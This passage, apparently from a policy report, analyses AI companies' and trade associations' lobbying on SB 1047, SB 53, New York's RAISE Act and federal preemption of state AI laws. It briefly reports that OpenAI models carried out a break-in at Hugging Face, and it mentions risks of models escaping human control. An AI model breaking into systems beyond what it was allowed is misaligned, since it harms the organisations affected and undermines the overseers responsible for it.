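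Anthropic proposed a lower threshold of $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever was greater, but that would still have left the original developer responsible for cheap alterations. This problem was worst for open-weight models. Mozilla (2024) joined Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI in a letter of 8 August that raised deep concerns about the bill's effect on open source.

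Opponents had won more concessions on the shutdown rule. The June amendments exempted altered models outside the developer's control and allowed a developer to build the shutdown into its hardware. The coalition still objected to a "kill switch" in August, now mainly because cloud customers might leave American providers.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August (Ghaffary, 2024). The associations then appealed to the governor. CCIA (2024) wrote that the amendments had left most of the core concerns unaddressed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also asked for a veto. In a joint letter, eight groups, including NetChoice (2024) and the technology industry association Chamber of Progress, called the harms in the bill "entirely theoretical".

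Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and ignored whether anyone used a model in a risky setting. The coalition had made the point about size in its August alert, but much further down than its complaints about liability. Newsom did not adopt the opponents' main arguments, and wrote that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve or no role for California in addressing national security risks.

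### What SB 53 left out

Wiener based SB 53 on a report that Newsom had requested from a group of experts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) compared SB 53 with the earlier bill and explained that Wiener had narrowed SB 53 further "to address opposition concerns". The table lists the duties beside the objections.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) | Who wanted it changed in 2024 |
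|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required | Required and public, content left to the company | Anthropic wanted companies to choose the content |
| Testing | Required before release | Summarise the assessments made under the company's plan | Meta |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | Anthropic wanted the state to act before harm only in extreme cases |
| Ability to shut down | Yes | No | California Chamber of Commerce coalition |
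| Outside audit | Yes | No | Anthropic worried about the wording |
| Liability | Quality of the plan counts in court | No such clause | The coalition opposed it, Anthropic wanted it |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anthropic |
| Checks on cloud customers | Yes | No | Anthropic and the coalition |
| Size threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | The coalition |
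| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | The coalition |

Almost everything that a developer or the coalition had opposed was removed or softened. Wiener dropped the outside audits that an early version of SB 53 would have required from 2030, although the expert report had stressed independent evaluation. He also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million.

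When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that it judged models by size. He later signed SB 53, which used the same computing threshold and added a test of the company's revenue, so the threshold was probably not the decisive problem with SB 1047.

### Who supported SB 53, and who asked for more

By September 2025, Anthropic was the only frontier developer among the registered supporters. In its letter, it told legislators that the bill would formalise what it and other leading companies already did, and that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety programmes. Both claims are plausible, and they explain why the bill appealed to Anthropic, which would have to change little while its rivals could no longer save money by doing less.

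| Organisation | SB 1047 in 2024 | SB 53 in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Support if amended, then cautiously favourable | Support |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Not registered, asked for a different way to comply |
| Google | Opposed | Not registered |
| Meta | Opposed | Not registered |
| Microsoft | Officially neutral | Not registered |
| xAI | Owner in favour | Not registered |
| California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, TechNet | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |
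| BSA | Opposed unless amended | Opposed |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed |

The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet wrote a joint letter that was much friendlier than the Chamber's alert the year before. They thanked Wiener for his amendments and did not attack the idea of published safety plans. But they wanted to remove the duty to justify redactions, and they thought existing law protected whistleblowers well enough. They also asked for flexibility on the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. If that grace period covered late incident reports, a developer could report an incident 75 days after discovering it without penalty.

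In 2024, the Chamber's coalition warned that SB 1047 would hurt start-ups, but in 2025 the three associations complained that SB 53 was too lenient on small developers. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build a powerful model. The argument has merit, since the governor's experts had made the same criticism of revenue thresholds. It also suits large developers, which would rather not be the only companies with duties.

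In August 2025, while the legislature was still considering SB 53, OpenAI's Lehane (2025) sent Newsom a letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. He proposed that California presume that companies complied with its rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice, according to PYMNTS. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign. It was trying to avoid a second regulator rather than the duties themselves, since the Code's requirements go further than SB 53's and include outside evaluators in many cases. Under OpenAI's plan, California would have relied on officials in Brussels to check compliance.

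The final bill lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept federal rules in place of its own if they are at least as strict. It has no such provision for foreign codes, so OpenAI got at most part of what it wanted. OpenAI made its request before the bill became law, in an attempt to shape it, and the request fits with the company's wider case for federal rules over state ones. The New Republic reported the request as if it came after the law's enactment, which makes it look like a plea for an exemption.

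### Changed minds or a weaker bill?

Anthropic's support for SB 53 owes more to changes in the bill than to changes at Anthropic. Most of the conditions in its July 2024 letter reappear in the enacted text:

- Companies decide what is in their safety plans, publish a redacted version and keep the original for five years.
- The state can penalise a company for breaking its own plan or misleading the public, but does not judge whether the plan is good enough.
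- The deadline for incident reports is 15 days, and the whistleblower rules cover employees but not contractors.
- No new agency sets standards, and cloud providers have no duty to check their customers.

But Anthropic did give up shared liability for a catastrophe, which it had called "the core of the proposal" in 2024 and which SB 53 does not include. Amodei had warned Newsom that with transparency alone, companies could publish very weak plans and face only public disapproval. SB 53's penalties are harsher than that, but $1 million is a small sum for a company with over $500 million in revenue, and it applies only if the company breaks the rules. In 2025, Anthropic told legislators that no major bill is perfect and criticised the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates", although Amodei had described the safety plans in the amended SB 1047 as flexible.

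The trade associations also softened their opposition. The committee's register shows 21 organisations against SB 1047 in June 2024 and nine against SB 53 in September 2025, all of which were on the earlier list. Four of the nine, including the California Chamber of Commerce, moved from outright opposition to "oppose unless amended", and four remained opposed. BSA, if it is the "Business Software Association" in the 2025 register, opposed SB 53 more firmly than SB 1047, although SB 53 was the weaker bill. The 2025 positions may be out of date, because the committee warned that some organisations had not had time to react to amendments published days earlier.

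Google, Meta and Microsoft do not appear in the 2025 register, so it offers no evidence that any of them changed position. Their absence suggests that at least the two that had written against SB 1047 found SB 53 less threatening. But the companies could also have left commenting to associations such as TechNet, to which Google and Meta belonged.

### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act, as the New York legislature passed it, shared much with SB 53, including published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It was stricter on several points that had divided companies in California. Developers had 72 hours to report an incident, the whistleblower rules covered contractors, and penalties reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Those were also the maximum penalties under SB 1047 for a model with $100 million in computing costs.

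Anthropic had asked California to change the deadline and the rule on contractors. When the New York bill passed, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote on X that the company had no official position, but that he was concerned about the bill's breadth and the risk to smaller companies.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The amendments cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million but kept the 72-hour deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result and asked for a federal law. OpenAI's tone had changed noticeably since August 2024, when it argued that states should leave frontier safety to the federal government. But it praised the New York law only after the governor had secured her amendments, when it could no longer stop the law and had little to lose by welcoming it.

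### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

Better evidence of a change of mind comes from August 2026. Alex Goryachev (2026), a business writer, reports that OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by adding stricter cybersecurity rules and monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation. The company cited its models' July break-in at Hugging Face as the reason. OpenAI was not among SB 53's registered opponents, and its letter to Newsom had asked for another way to comply, though Goryachev says the company had opposed the law.

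The request fits Lehane's September essay, and it went beyond what SB 53's critics and supporters had agreed on a year earlier. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, because Wiener had narrowed several definitions to cover actual harm. The July break-in injured nobody, so SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report it. SB 1047's June 2024 text would have covered a model that acted without a user's request in a way that materially increased the risk of a critical harm, and the break-in might have met that test.

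## Should federal law override state AI laws?

A company that dislikes a state AI law can lobby state officials against it, as several did in California, or ask Congress to override it. Since early 2025, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the largest trade associations have all complained to the federal government about differing state rules. They agree much less about which federal duties, if any, should replace the state ones.

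Congress can override state laws because the Constitution ranks federal law above them. Preemption comes in three degrees:

- A moratorium stops states from regulating and puts nothing in place of their rules.
- A replacement standard, or ceiling, sets federal duties and stops states from adding to them.
- A federal minimum, or floor, sets federal duties and lets states go further.

New York gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. A federal moratorium on state AI laws would remove both deadlines. A federal 15-day deadline would cancel New York's shorter one if it were a ceiling on how strict state rules could be, but not if it were a floor.

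Preemption bills also differ in scope. Congress could override only state laws on how companies develop models, such as California's SB 53, or also laws on how businesses use them, such as Colorado's. Companies that say they favour preemption can therefore want very different bills.

### What companies offered in 2025

OpenAI (2025) made the most explicit offer in its March 2025 letter on the AI Action Plan. It proposed that developers work with the Commerce Department on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The government could evaluate their models, and participating companies would get classified threat information, an easier route to federal contracts, and protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI gave California's vetoed SB 1047 as an example of such rules.

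OpenAI did not offer to accept a federal safety duty in exchange for relief from state laws. Fortune (2025) pointed out that most leading developers had already promised the Biden administration tests similar to those OpenAI proposed, so companies would have given up little. The one new element was that developers that declined to take part would still face state law. This gives them a real incentive to join, but OpenAI did not propose requiring participants to act on the test results.

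Google asked the government to preempt a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier development and replace it with what Fortune described as a unified national framework focused on national security. Meta warned that fragmented state rules would raise compliance costs and stifle innovation, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. This warning does not make clear whether Meta would accept a federal law with the same duties. The venture capital firms in the Harvard study of the docket leaned furthest towards deregulation, which suggests that they cared more about having fewer rules than uniform ones.

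### The regulatory reform docket

In autumn 2025, OSTP asked about federal rules that hinder AI, and trade associations named many. TechNet objected to a rule that warning devices must be placed around a truck within ten minutes of its stopping on a highway, which a truck with no driver cannot do. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted a "safe harbor" for lenders, who must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when a complex model makes those reasons hard to identify. The Chamber also asked for narrow exemptions from criminal law that would make safety testing easier by letting testers check whether models produce child sexual abuse material.

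TechNet wanted regulators to presume that companies following NIST's voluntary risk framework meet their main legal obligations. Following the framework would give a company a legal defence but would still not be required by law.

Both associations also raised state law without being asked, and the Chamber did so before answering OSTP's questions. This is good evidence that preemption was a priority for both.

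TechNet (2025) asked for a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until the federal government adopted its own framework and standards. States would keep some room to regulate high-risk consumer products where no existing rule applied. The same letter argued that AI-specific rules are justified only where existing law leaves proven gaps. These requests are in tension, because a moratorium that lasts until federal rules are adopted gives companies a reason to want those rules delayed.

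The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) wanted a single national standard, with exceptions for fields such as insurance that states already regulate. It thought new federal rules should address only specific, tangible harms, and that discrimination claims about AI should require proof of intent. Colorado's 2024 law did not require proof of intent, so the Chamber was asking for a weaker rule as well as a uniform one.

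In October, OpenAI (2025) focused its letter on manufacturing, energy, workers and national security. Its four main requests did not include preemption, which was the first proposal in its March letter. The change may only reflect that OpenAI was answering a different question.

### The federal attempts

Congress and the White House have tried to limit state AI law at least six times since May 2025.

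| Date | Attempt | State rules affected | Offered in their place | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Moratorium in the House budget bill | Most AI regulation, for ten years | Nothing | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Those the administration considers burdensome | A call for a national framework | No state law displaced by the order itself |
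| March 2026 | White House recommendations to Congress | Those that impose "undue burdens" | A light national standard | Congress has not enacted them |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a House draft | Rules on developing models, for three years | Safety frameworks, audits, whistleblower protection | Sponsors reworked its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Audits, verifiers, emergency orders | Not enacted |
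| September 2026 | Senate draft | State AI laws, exact scope unpublished | A duty of care, power to block releases | Talks stalled |

Of these, the executive order had the weakest legal basis. When President Trump announced a "ONE RULE" order in December 2025, an article in the National Law Review pointed to a footnote in OpenAI's March letter, where OpenAI wrote that preemption "will require an act of Congress". The order he signed directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states. Four months later, the department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado.

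The White House recommendations of March 2026 would preserve some state authority, according to Biometric Update. The more specific House draft that followed in June would have displaced California's rule that developers publish summaries of their training data, as well as the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would have left alone state laws on the use or deployment of models.

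The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defended the draft as "cooperative federalism", in which state attorneys general would help enforce one federal standard, and compared it to the Clean Air Act. The comparison works for enforcement, but the Clean Air Act also lets states set stricter limits for factories and power stations, whereas the draft would have stopped states from setting stricter rules for frontier developers.

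The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause over seven weeks of feedback, according to Capitol Releases. The resulting FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for deployers and users, their protections for children and control of their own purchasing, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The federal bill has no whistleblower protections, but California's would probably survive because they fall outside the three areas. Americans for Responsible Innovation called the bill an improvement but still objected to the preemption.

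Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated a bill that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the government could also stop the release of some models, subject to a challenge in court. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, then publicly raised concerns (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

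Each round of preemption proposals included stronger safety rules, from none in May 2025 to a duty of care and a power to block models in September 2026. The most likely reason is that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. The 99 to 1 vote there had shown that a moratorium without safety rules had almost no support, so anyone who wanted preemption had to offer Democrats some safety duties.

The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard.

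### How the positions divided in 2026

In a July letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, BSA (2026) made the broadest request of the year, asking for a national standard that covers both the development and the use of AI and preempts corresponding state obligations. This breadth suits companies that sell business software, because state laws on hiring or lending affect their products more than frontier safety laws do. In return, BSA would accept frontier rules limited to models that could give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction or advanced cyberattacks. It opposed routine reporting of confidential information to regulators.

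Roll Call reported that NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, broadly supported the June House draft but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime". The audits were a large part of what the sponsors offered in exchange for overriding state law, so NetChoice wanted state law overridden with lighter auditing requirements.

OpenAI took a different approach from its 2025 letter in an essay by Lehane on "reverse federalism", summarised by Pielemeier and colleagues. Under this approach, state laws would serve as a bridge to an eventual national standard, and each would require a public safety framework, incident reporting and independent audits. The federal government would handle national security and highly technical reviews, and states would lead on child safety, energy and education.

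This is a considerable change for a company that sought protection from state frontier rules in March 2025. The listed duties go beyond SB 53, which has no audit requirement. The practical appeal is that near-identical state laws would give OpenAI most of the uniformity it wanted without waiting for Congress.

Anthropic opposes federal preemption unless the federal law meets or exceeds the standards in Anthropic's own proposal, according to Pielemeier and colleagues. This condition is hard to apply to the FRONTIER Act, which falls short of the proposal on its training threshold and on whistleblowers but gives the Commerce Secretary a power to suspend models that is firmer than anything in Anthropic's list of recommended provisions. The bill fails if it must match the proposal on every duty, but it might meet the condition if judged as a whole.

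Google took no explicit position on preemption in its 2026 paper, although it had asked for preemption a year earlier. This omission doesn't show that Google has withdrawn the request. To Pielemeier and colleagues, Google appears to defer to federal authority on national security.

The clearest opposition to overriding state laws came from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, in a letter to the Senate on 16 September. They asked for mandatory government safety standards, mandatory independent evaluation, and a "strong floor" that states could exceed. They warned against giving up strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Public Knowledge, one of the signers, also backed the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from going further in three areas. It evidently prefers a floor but will accept narrow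 limits on state law if the federal duties are strong enough.

### What a patchwork costs

The business argument for preemption is that following many different laws is expensive. In their letters, companies and trade associations mostly support this argument by counting bills. OpenAI cited 781 by March 2025, and by October TechNet counted over 1,000 and the Chamber more than 1,100. Legislators had introduced these bills but not necessarily passed them, and most had nothing to do with frontier models. Trahan's office gave only three examples of state laws that the FRONTIER Act is meant to displace.

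The Chamber also cited a forecast by the Common Sense Institute, a research group, that Colorado's 2024 law could leave the state with up to 40,000 fewer jobs and nearly $7 billion less in output. Colorado replaced the law before it took effect, so nobody can check the forecast. The Chamber put the cost of California's new privacy regulations, which include rules on automated decisions, at half a billion dollars but cited no source.

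Even if both estimates are right, they measure the cost of strict laws, while the argument for uniformity depends on the extra cost of laws that differ between states. If Congress copied Colorado's 2024 law word for word, those differences would disappear, but businesses in the other 49 states would pay more.

Differing state laws can add little to a developer's costs. A developer can meet both New York's deadline for incident reports and California's usual one by keeping to New York's, with little extra work beyond a second form. Differing definitions cause more trouble. TechNet complained that states define "high-risk AI" and "automated decision systems" in conflicting ways, so a company may need several compliance programmes for one product. The complaint is reasonable, but the problem affects employers and software sellers working in many states more than frontier developers. None of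 the three letters includes an estimate of the cost.

The Chamber reported that most small-business owners expect differing state laws to raise their costs. It also reported that nearly 60% of small businesses use generative AI, up almost 20% in a year. Use grew despite the threat of state regulation, though a bill costs a business little until it becomes law.

A stronger argument for federal law is about representation and doesn't depend on cost figures. If companies find it simpler to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, legislators in California or New York end up deciding for the whole country, and voters in other states have no say.

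### What states can try

Supporters of state laws reply that states can test different rules and Congress can copy the good ones. The June House draft copied SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and its 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent dangers.

It is harder to show that the copied rules work. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and neither the industry letters nor the safety groups' letter has data on whether it has reduced risk. Colorado's experience supports both sides. The 2024 law that its legislators replaced did not bind any other state, but businesses in Colorado spent two years preparing for duties that never began.

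Catastrophic risks also limit the argument for letting states experiment. A dangerous model released in a state with weak rules could hurt people everywhere, and tests for weapons-related abilities may need classified information that state officials lack. These are good reasons to have a federal law, but they don't justify stopping states from adding to it without some evidence that the additions do harm.

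Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would turn a floor into a ceiling while the technology was still moving fast. The June draft partly addressed this concern, because its preemption would have ended after three years. But the powers of the federal testing centre, CAISI, would have expired at the same time, so Congress would have had to renew them or leave the states to start regulating again.

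The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness. According to its summary, the Act lets a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If smaller or cheaper models became dangerous, the official could not extend the federal duties to their developers. States could still regulate how people use those models, but they could not require the developers to publish safety plans, hire auditors or report incidents.

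## Do trade associations speak for their members?

Trade associations wrote many of the firmest letters described so far. BSA asked Congress for the broadest override of state law in 2026, and the California Chamber of Commerce led the campaign against SB 1047. Companies that train frontier models pay dues to several such groups, but an association's letter is usually better evidence of what no important member was prepared to oppose than of what the members want.

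### How an association reaches a position

Staff usually write the first draft of a letter, often by updating an earlier one. They send it to a committee of the members' lobbyists and lawyers, who may have only a few days to suggest changes. Staff tend to treat silence as consent. If a company objects strongly to a sentence, staff soften it, remove it or ask the board to decide. Ten associations wanted a longer deadline for the EU's Code of Practice in the summer of 2024 because this process takes time.

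Members seldom need a formal veto. A company that dislikes a position can threaten to leave, and associations take the threat seriously because large companies generally pay higher dues. Staff also have little reason to quarrel with members over one subject when those members pay them for help with dozens of others.

Suppose an association has 40 members. Three want a law requiring independent audits, two would fight it, and 35 don't care. If the committee voted, it would support the law three to two. If staff instead leave out anything that a member strongly opposes, the association's comment letter won't mention audits, although 38 of the 40 members could accept them. Because associations rarely publish their drafts or the objections to them, outsiders can't distinguish this association from one in which nobody has thought about audits.

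### Why broad associations ask for little

Bauer, Pool and Dexter's *American Business and Public Policy* (1963), a study of the American fight over tariffs in the 1950s, found that associations whose members disagreed about trade tended to say little or nothing about it. Later writers often describe the positions of divided associations as the lowest common denominator, meaning the most that every member will accept. Associations with broader memberships are likely to have less common ground.

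Schmitter and Streeck argued in *The Organization of Business Interests* (1999) that an association has to keep its members by defending what they want and keep its access to officials by offering them something they can use. These aims can conflict, since an association that opposes every proposal may please its members but lose its place in the negotiations.

The US Chamber of Commerce avoids questions that split its members, so the political scientist Mark Smith used its positions in *American Business and Political Power* (2000) to identify the issues on which American business was united. He found that business did not reliably win on these issues, because they also attract public attention, and elections and public opinion then strongly influence the outcome.

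Trade associations often find it easiest to agree on keeping things as they are. Ten of them, for example, wrote to the Commerce Secretary asking to keep NIST's risk framework voluntary. The signers, which BSA listed, represented car makers, banks, mobile networks and cable companies as well as software firms. All of their members could accept a voluntary framework that many already used. The letter doesn't show what any of them would say about a compulsory one.

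Members can also agree on a bolder position when they all feel threatened. In early 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that discourages others from doing business with a company. CCIA (2026) announced that it had protested to the White House along with BSA, TechNet and the software association SIIA. Any American technology company could be given the same label, so members that compete with Anthropic had a reason to agree.

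ITI, TechNet and other groups then joined CCIA in a court brief supporting the company. Broadband Breakfast's *Is it Easy or Tricky to Defend Big Tech* noted that CCIA criticised President Trump more sharply in its own statement than the groups had together. This difference fits the lowest-common-denominator argument.

### Who belongs to what

Each of the main frontier developers belongs to several associations. BSA listed 44 members in a footnote to its letter of 10 July 2026 to the Senate Commerce Committee. TechNet welcomed OpenAI, the data company Scale AI and two others as members. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) named Google and Amazon as members of Chamber of Progress. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules* listed Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google as members of INCOMPAS, a communications industry association.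 The table combines these memberships with those mentioned earlier and adds Amazon and Meta to the Frontier Model Forum, which they joined in 2024. It shows the minimum number of memberships, because few associations make it easy to check every member.

| Company | Associations |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | BSA, ITI, TechNet, Frontier Model Forum |
| Microsoft | BSA, ITI, INCOMPAS, Frontier Model Forum |
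| Google | ITI, TechNet, Chamber of Progress, INCOMPAS, Frontier Model Forum |
| Meta | TechNet, INCOMPAS, Frontier Model Forum |
| Amazon | Chamber of Progress, INCOMPAS, Frontier Model Forum |
| Anthropic | ITI (as of June 2026), Frontier Model Forum |
| IBM | BSA |
| Cohere | BSA |

Overlapping memberships make it easy to count the same company more than once. If OpenAI, BSA, ITI and TechNet each file a letter in one docket, a researcher may count four separate industry positions, although OpenAI helps fund all three associations.

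A company's trade associations can take different positions on the same bill. In September 2025, Chamber of Progress opposed California's SB 53 outright, while TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it. Google belonged to both groups and did not register a position of its own. At least one of the associations, and possibly both, therefore did not express exactly Google's view.

Associations can also lobby for policies that companies would rather not champion themselves. In June 2025, INCOMPAS's head, former congressman Chip Pickering, lobbied for the ten-year freeze on state AI laws on behalf of members that included Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google. PYMNTS, citing the Financial Times, reported that the campaign had divided the AI industry. Researchers who read only the companies' own letters would miss this kind of lobbying, but if they assumed that every INCOMPAS member supported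 the freeze, they would probably be wrong about some of them.

### BSA's letter beside OpenAI and Cohere

BSA's July letter is an unusually good test of whether a trade association speaks for its members. OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and Cohere, a Canadian company that builds AI models for businesses, were all members when BSA sent it. OpenAI had published its blueprint for federal law in June. Five days after BSA's letter, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) repeated OpenAI's call for public safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits.

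Cohere has written less about these duties. Cohere (2025) told the White House in its letter on the AI Action Plan that it opposed blanket licensing or certification of models, approval before release, and any compulsory sharing of proprietary information. It wanted existing agencies to regulate AI in their own sectors. In September 2026 its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, added to these views in an essay on the company's site, Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*

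| Obligation | BSA, July 2026 | OpenAI, June and July 2026 | Cohere, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Silent | Required every year for large developers | Against blanket certification, critical of evaluators that the companies they rate pay |
| Published safety framework | Silent | Required, with redactions | Against forced disclosure of trade secrets |
| Incident reporting | Narrow, if lawmakers require it at all | Required | Favours voluntary sharing of threat information |
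| Disclosure to regulators | Against routine reporting | Regular results for the federal testing centre | Against compulsory sharing of proprietary information |
| Risks that frontier rules cover | Weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks | Also loss of control, misalignment and self-improving AI | Known, measurable or observable risks |

The clearest conflict is over disclosure to regulators. BSA accepted that officials may ask for documents when they suspect a violation, but it did not want "a routine, proactive reporting obligation", arguing that regular reports would be burdensome and could expose trade secrets. In its blueprint, OpenAI wanted developers to give CAISI, the federal testing centre, measurements of how much AI is speeding up its own development. Outside assessors would also send CAISI their findings, and both duties would apply even when no violation was suspected.

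The two positions are a little closer than they seem. BSA objected in a passage about transparency in general, while OpenAI's proposal covers only the most advanced developers and would give CAISI no power to stop a release. But BSA's passage made no exception for frontier models. A senator who read only the association's letter would reasonably conclude that its members, including OpenAI, disliked regular reporting.

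BSA's position on incident reporting was narrower than OpenAI's but did not contradict it. BSA described what a reporting duty should look like "to the extent that" lawmakers impose one, and gave the theft or unauthorised modification of model weights as an example of what to report. OpenAI also wanted reports of dangerous behaviour by a deployed model. BSA asked for enough time to report and a single national office to receive the reports. BSA's position is conditional support at most, and a cautious coder might call it an attempt to limit the burden of any such duty.

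OpenAI and BSA differ similarly on the scope of frontier rules. OpenAI's list of risks includes the weapons and cyberattacks that BSA named, and adds models that escape human control. BSA also asked that the rules cover only models that exceed a high threshold for computing power and meet a capabilities test, so a model trained with less computing power would be exempt however dangerous it was. Most of BSA's members would never come near such a threshold, and the few that might would have less to comply with. BSA didn't say who would test a model's capabilities to decide whether the law applied.

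BSA and OpenAI both wanted hidden technical markers that identify AI-generated images and video. Both also asked Congress to establish CAISI permanently in law, though for different purposes. BSA listed CAISI among measures to speed up the adoption of AI, while OpenAI wanted it to examine the most capable models before release, a duty on developers that BSA did not mention.

OpenAI and BSA both wanted federal law to override state law, but BSA wanted it to override more. OpenAI (2026) supported this only for state laws on frontier safety, once a comprehensive federal framework is in place, whereas BSA's national standard would also displace state laws on the use of AI.

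### Does the silence on audits mean disagreement?

BSA never mentioned audits, the duty on which its members most clearly disagree. OpenAI wants audits, IBM has preferred voluntary assessments, and Gomez's essay gives a reason to distrust audits. In 1975, he wrote, the US securities regulator recognised three credit-rating firms without publishing criteria for adding others. Bond issuers paid the firms for their ratings, and the firms later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

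OpenAI's plan would address part of this objection, because CAISI would set standards for assessors, certify new ones and give them grants. But the developer would still hire its own auditor, so the conflict of interest Gomez described would remain.

The two companies also differ over cooperation between rivals. According to *Les entreprises ne devraient pas s'autoréguler sur la sécurité en IA* (La Presse Canadienne, 2026), Gomez told an investment summit in Toronto that the public should be alarmed when a chief executive asks for looser antitrust law, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei had. OpenAI's June blueprint had made a related request for legal certainty that would let developers share threat intelligence and evaluation methods. BSA didn't address this subject either.

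The lowest-common-denominator argument would explain both omissions, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. Gomez published his essay two months after BSA's letter, and nobody outside the association knows whether Cohere objected to anything in the draft. BSA covered seven priorities in three pages and may have thought audits weren't worth the space. Many of its members sell business software and would never face a frontier audit, so indifference is also a plausible explanation.

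The argument works less well for disclosure to regulators. If BSA had included only what every member accepted, it should have left this topic out too, given what OpenAI had published five weeks earlier. Perhaps OpenAI read the passage as being about ordinary business software and did not object. Or the many members that don't train frontier models may have outweighed one that does. On this point, BSA's position was much closer to Cohere's than to OpenAI's.

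An earlier letter also suggests that BSA and OpenAI disagreed. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025) reported that BSA, CCIA, NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and others criticized New York's frontier bill in May 2025 for regulating models before release. In June 2026 OpenAI listed the resulting law among those it supported. The governor had reduced the penalties in between, so BSA and OpenAI were judging different texts, and this is weaker evidence of disagreement than the July letter.

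### ITI and the US Chamber

ITI has 80 member companies, from chip makers to frontier developers. Mike Flynn, one of its senior vice presidents, gave written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June, nine days after OpenAI published its blueprint (Flynn 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*). He named OpenAI, Google and Microsoft as members. His only request on frontier model safety was that Congress write CAISI into law and increase its funding so that it could continue to assess models and develop security standards.

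Flynn did not mention audits, published safety frameworks or reports of safety incidents, which is consistent with a divided membership. Pielemeier and colleagues describe how, by November, Google and OpenAI were proposing different national bodies and Microsoft's last detailed plan was a licensing scheme. Companies with these different plans could all support CAISI's budget.

But the hearing's subject is a simpler explanation for much of the silence. The Banking Committee handles export controls, and most of the testimony concerned electricity, critical minerals and the sale of American chips abroad. Flynn also warned that regulating models would affect cloud companies and chip makers, but he did not say which regulation he had in mind, so a coder should not record his warning as opposition to any particular duty.

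The US Chamber of Commerce is harder to compare with its members because it does not publish a full list of them. In October it testified in New York City against mandatory outside validation, while OpenAI has called for audits. A law could satisfy both, because the Chamber was defending ordinary business software and OpenAI's proposal concerns only frontier developers.

The Chamber and OpenAI differ more on which harms justify new rules. In 2025 the Chamber wanted federal rules limited to specific, tangible harms. OpenAI's first concerns include loss of control and AI that improves itself, which are mostly future dangers. The Chamber's testimony and Colorado letters contain nothing comparable to OpenAI's proposal on incident reporting by frontier developers. This is unsurprising, since many of the Chamber's members will never train a model.

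An association can also endorse a bill that some of its largest members have not publicly endorsed. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz proposed an AI framework and the SANDBOX Act, which would let companies apply for temporary relief from federal rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* has 25 names, including the US Chamber, ITI, TechNet, NetChoice, Meta and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Google. Those two companies may have disagreed with ITI, or they may have been content to let ITI speak for them and keep their own names off one senator's bill.

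### Members who object in public

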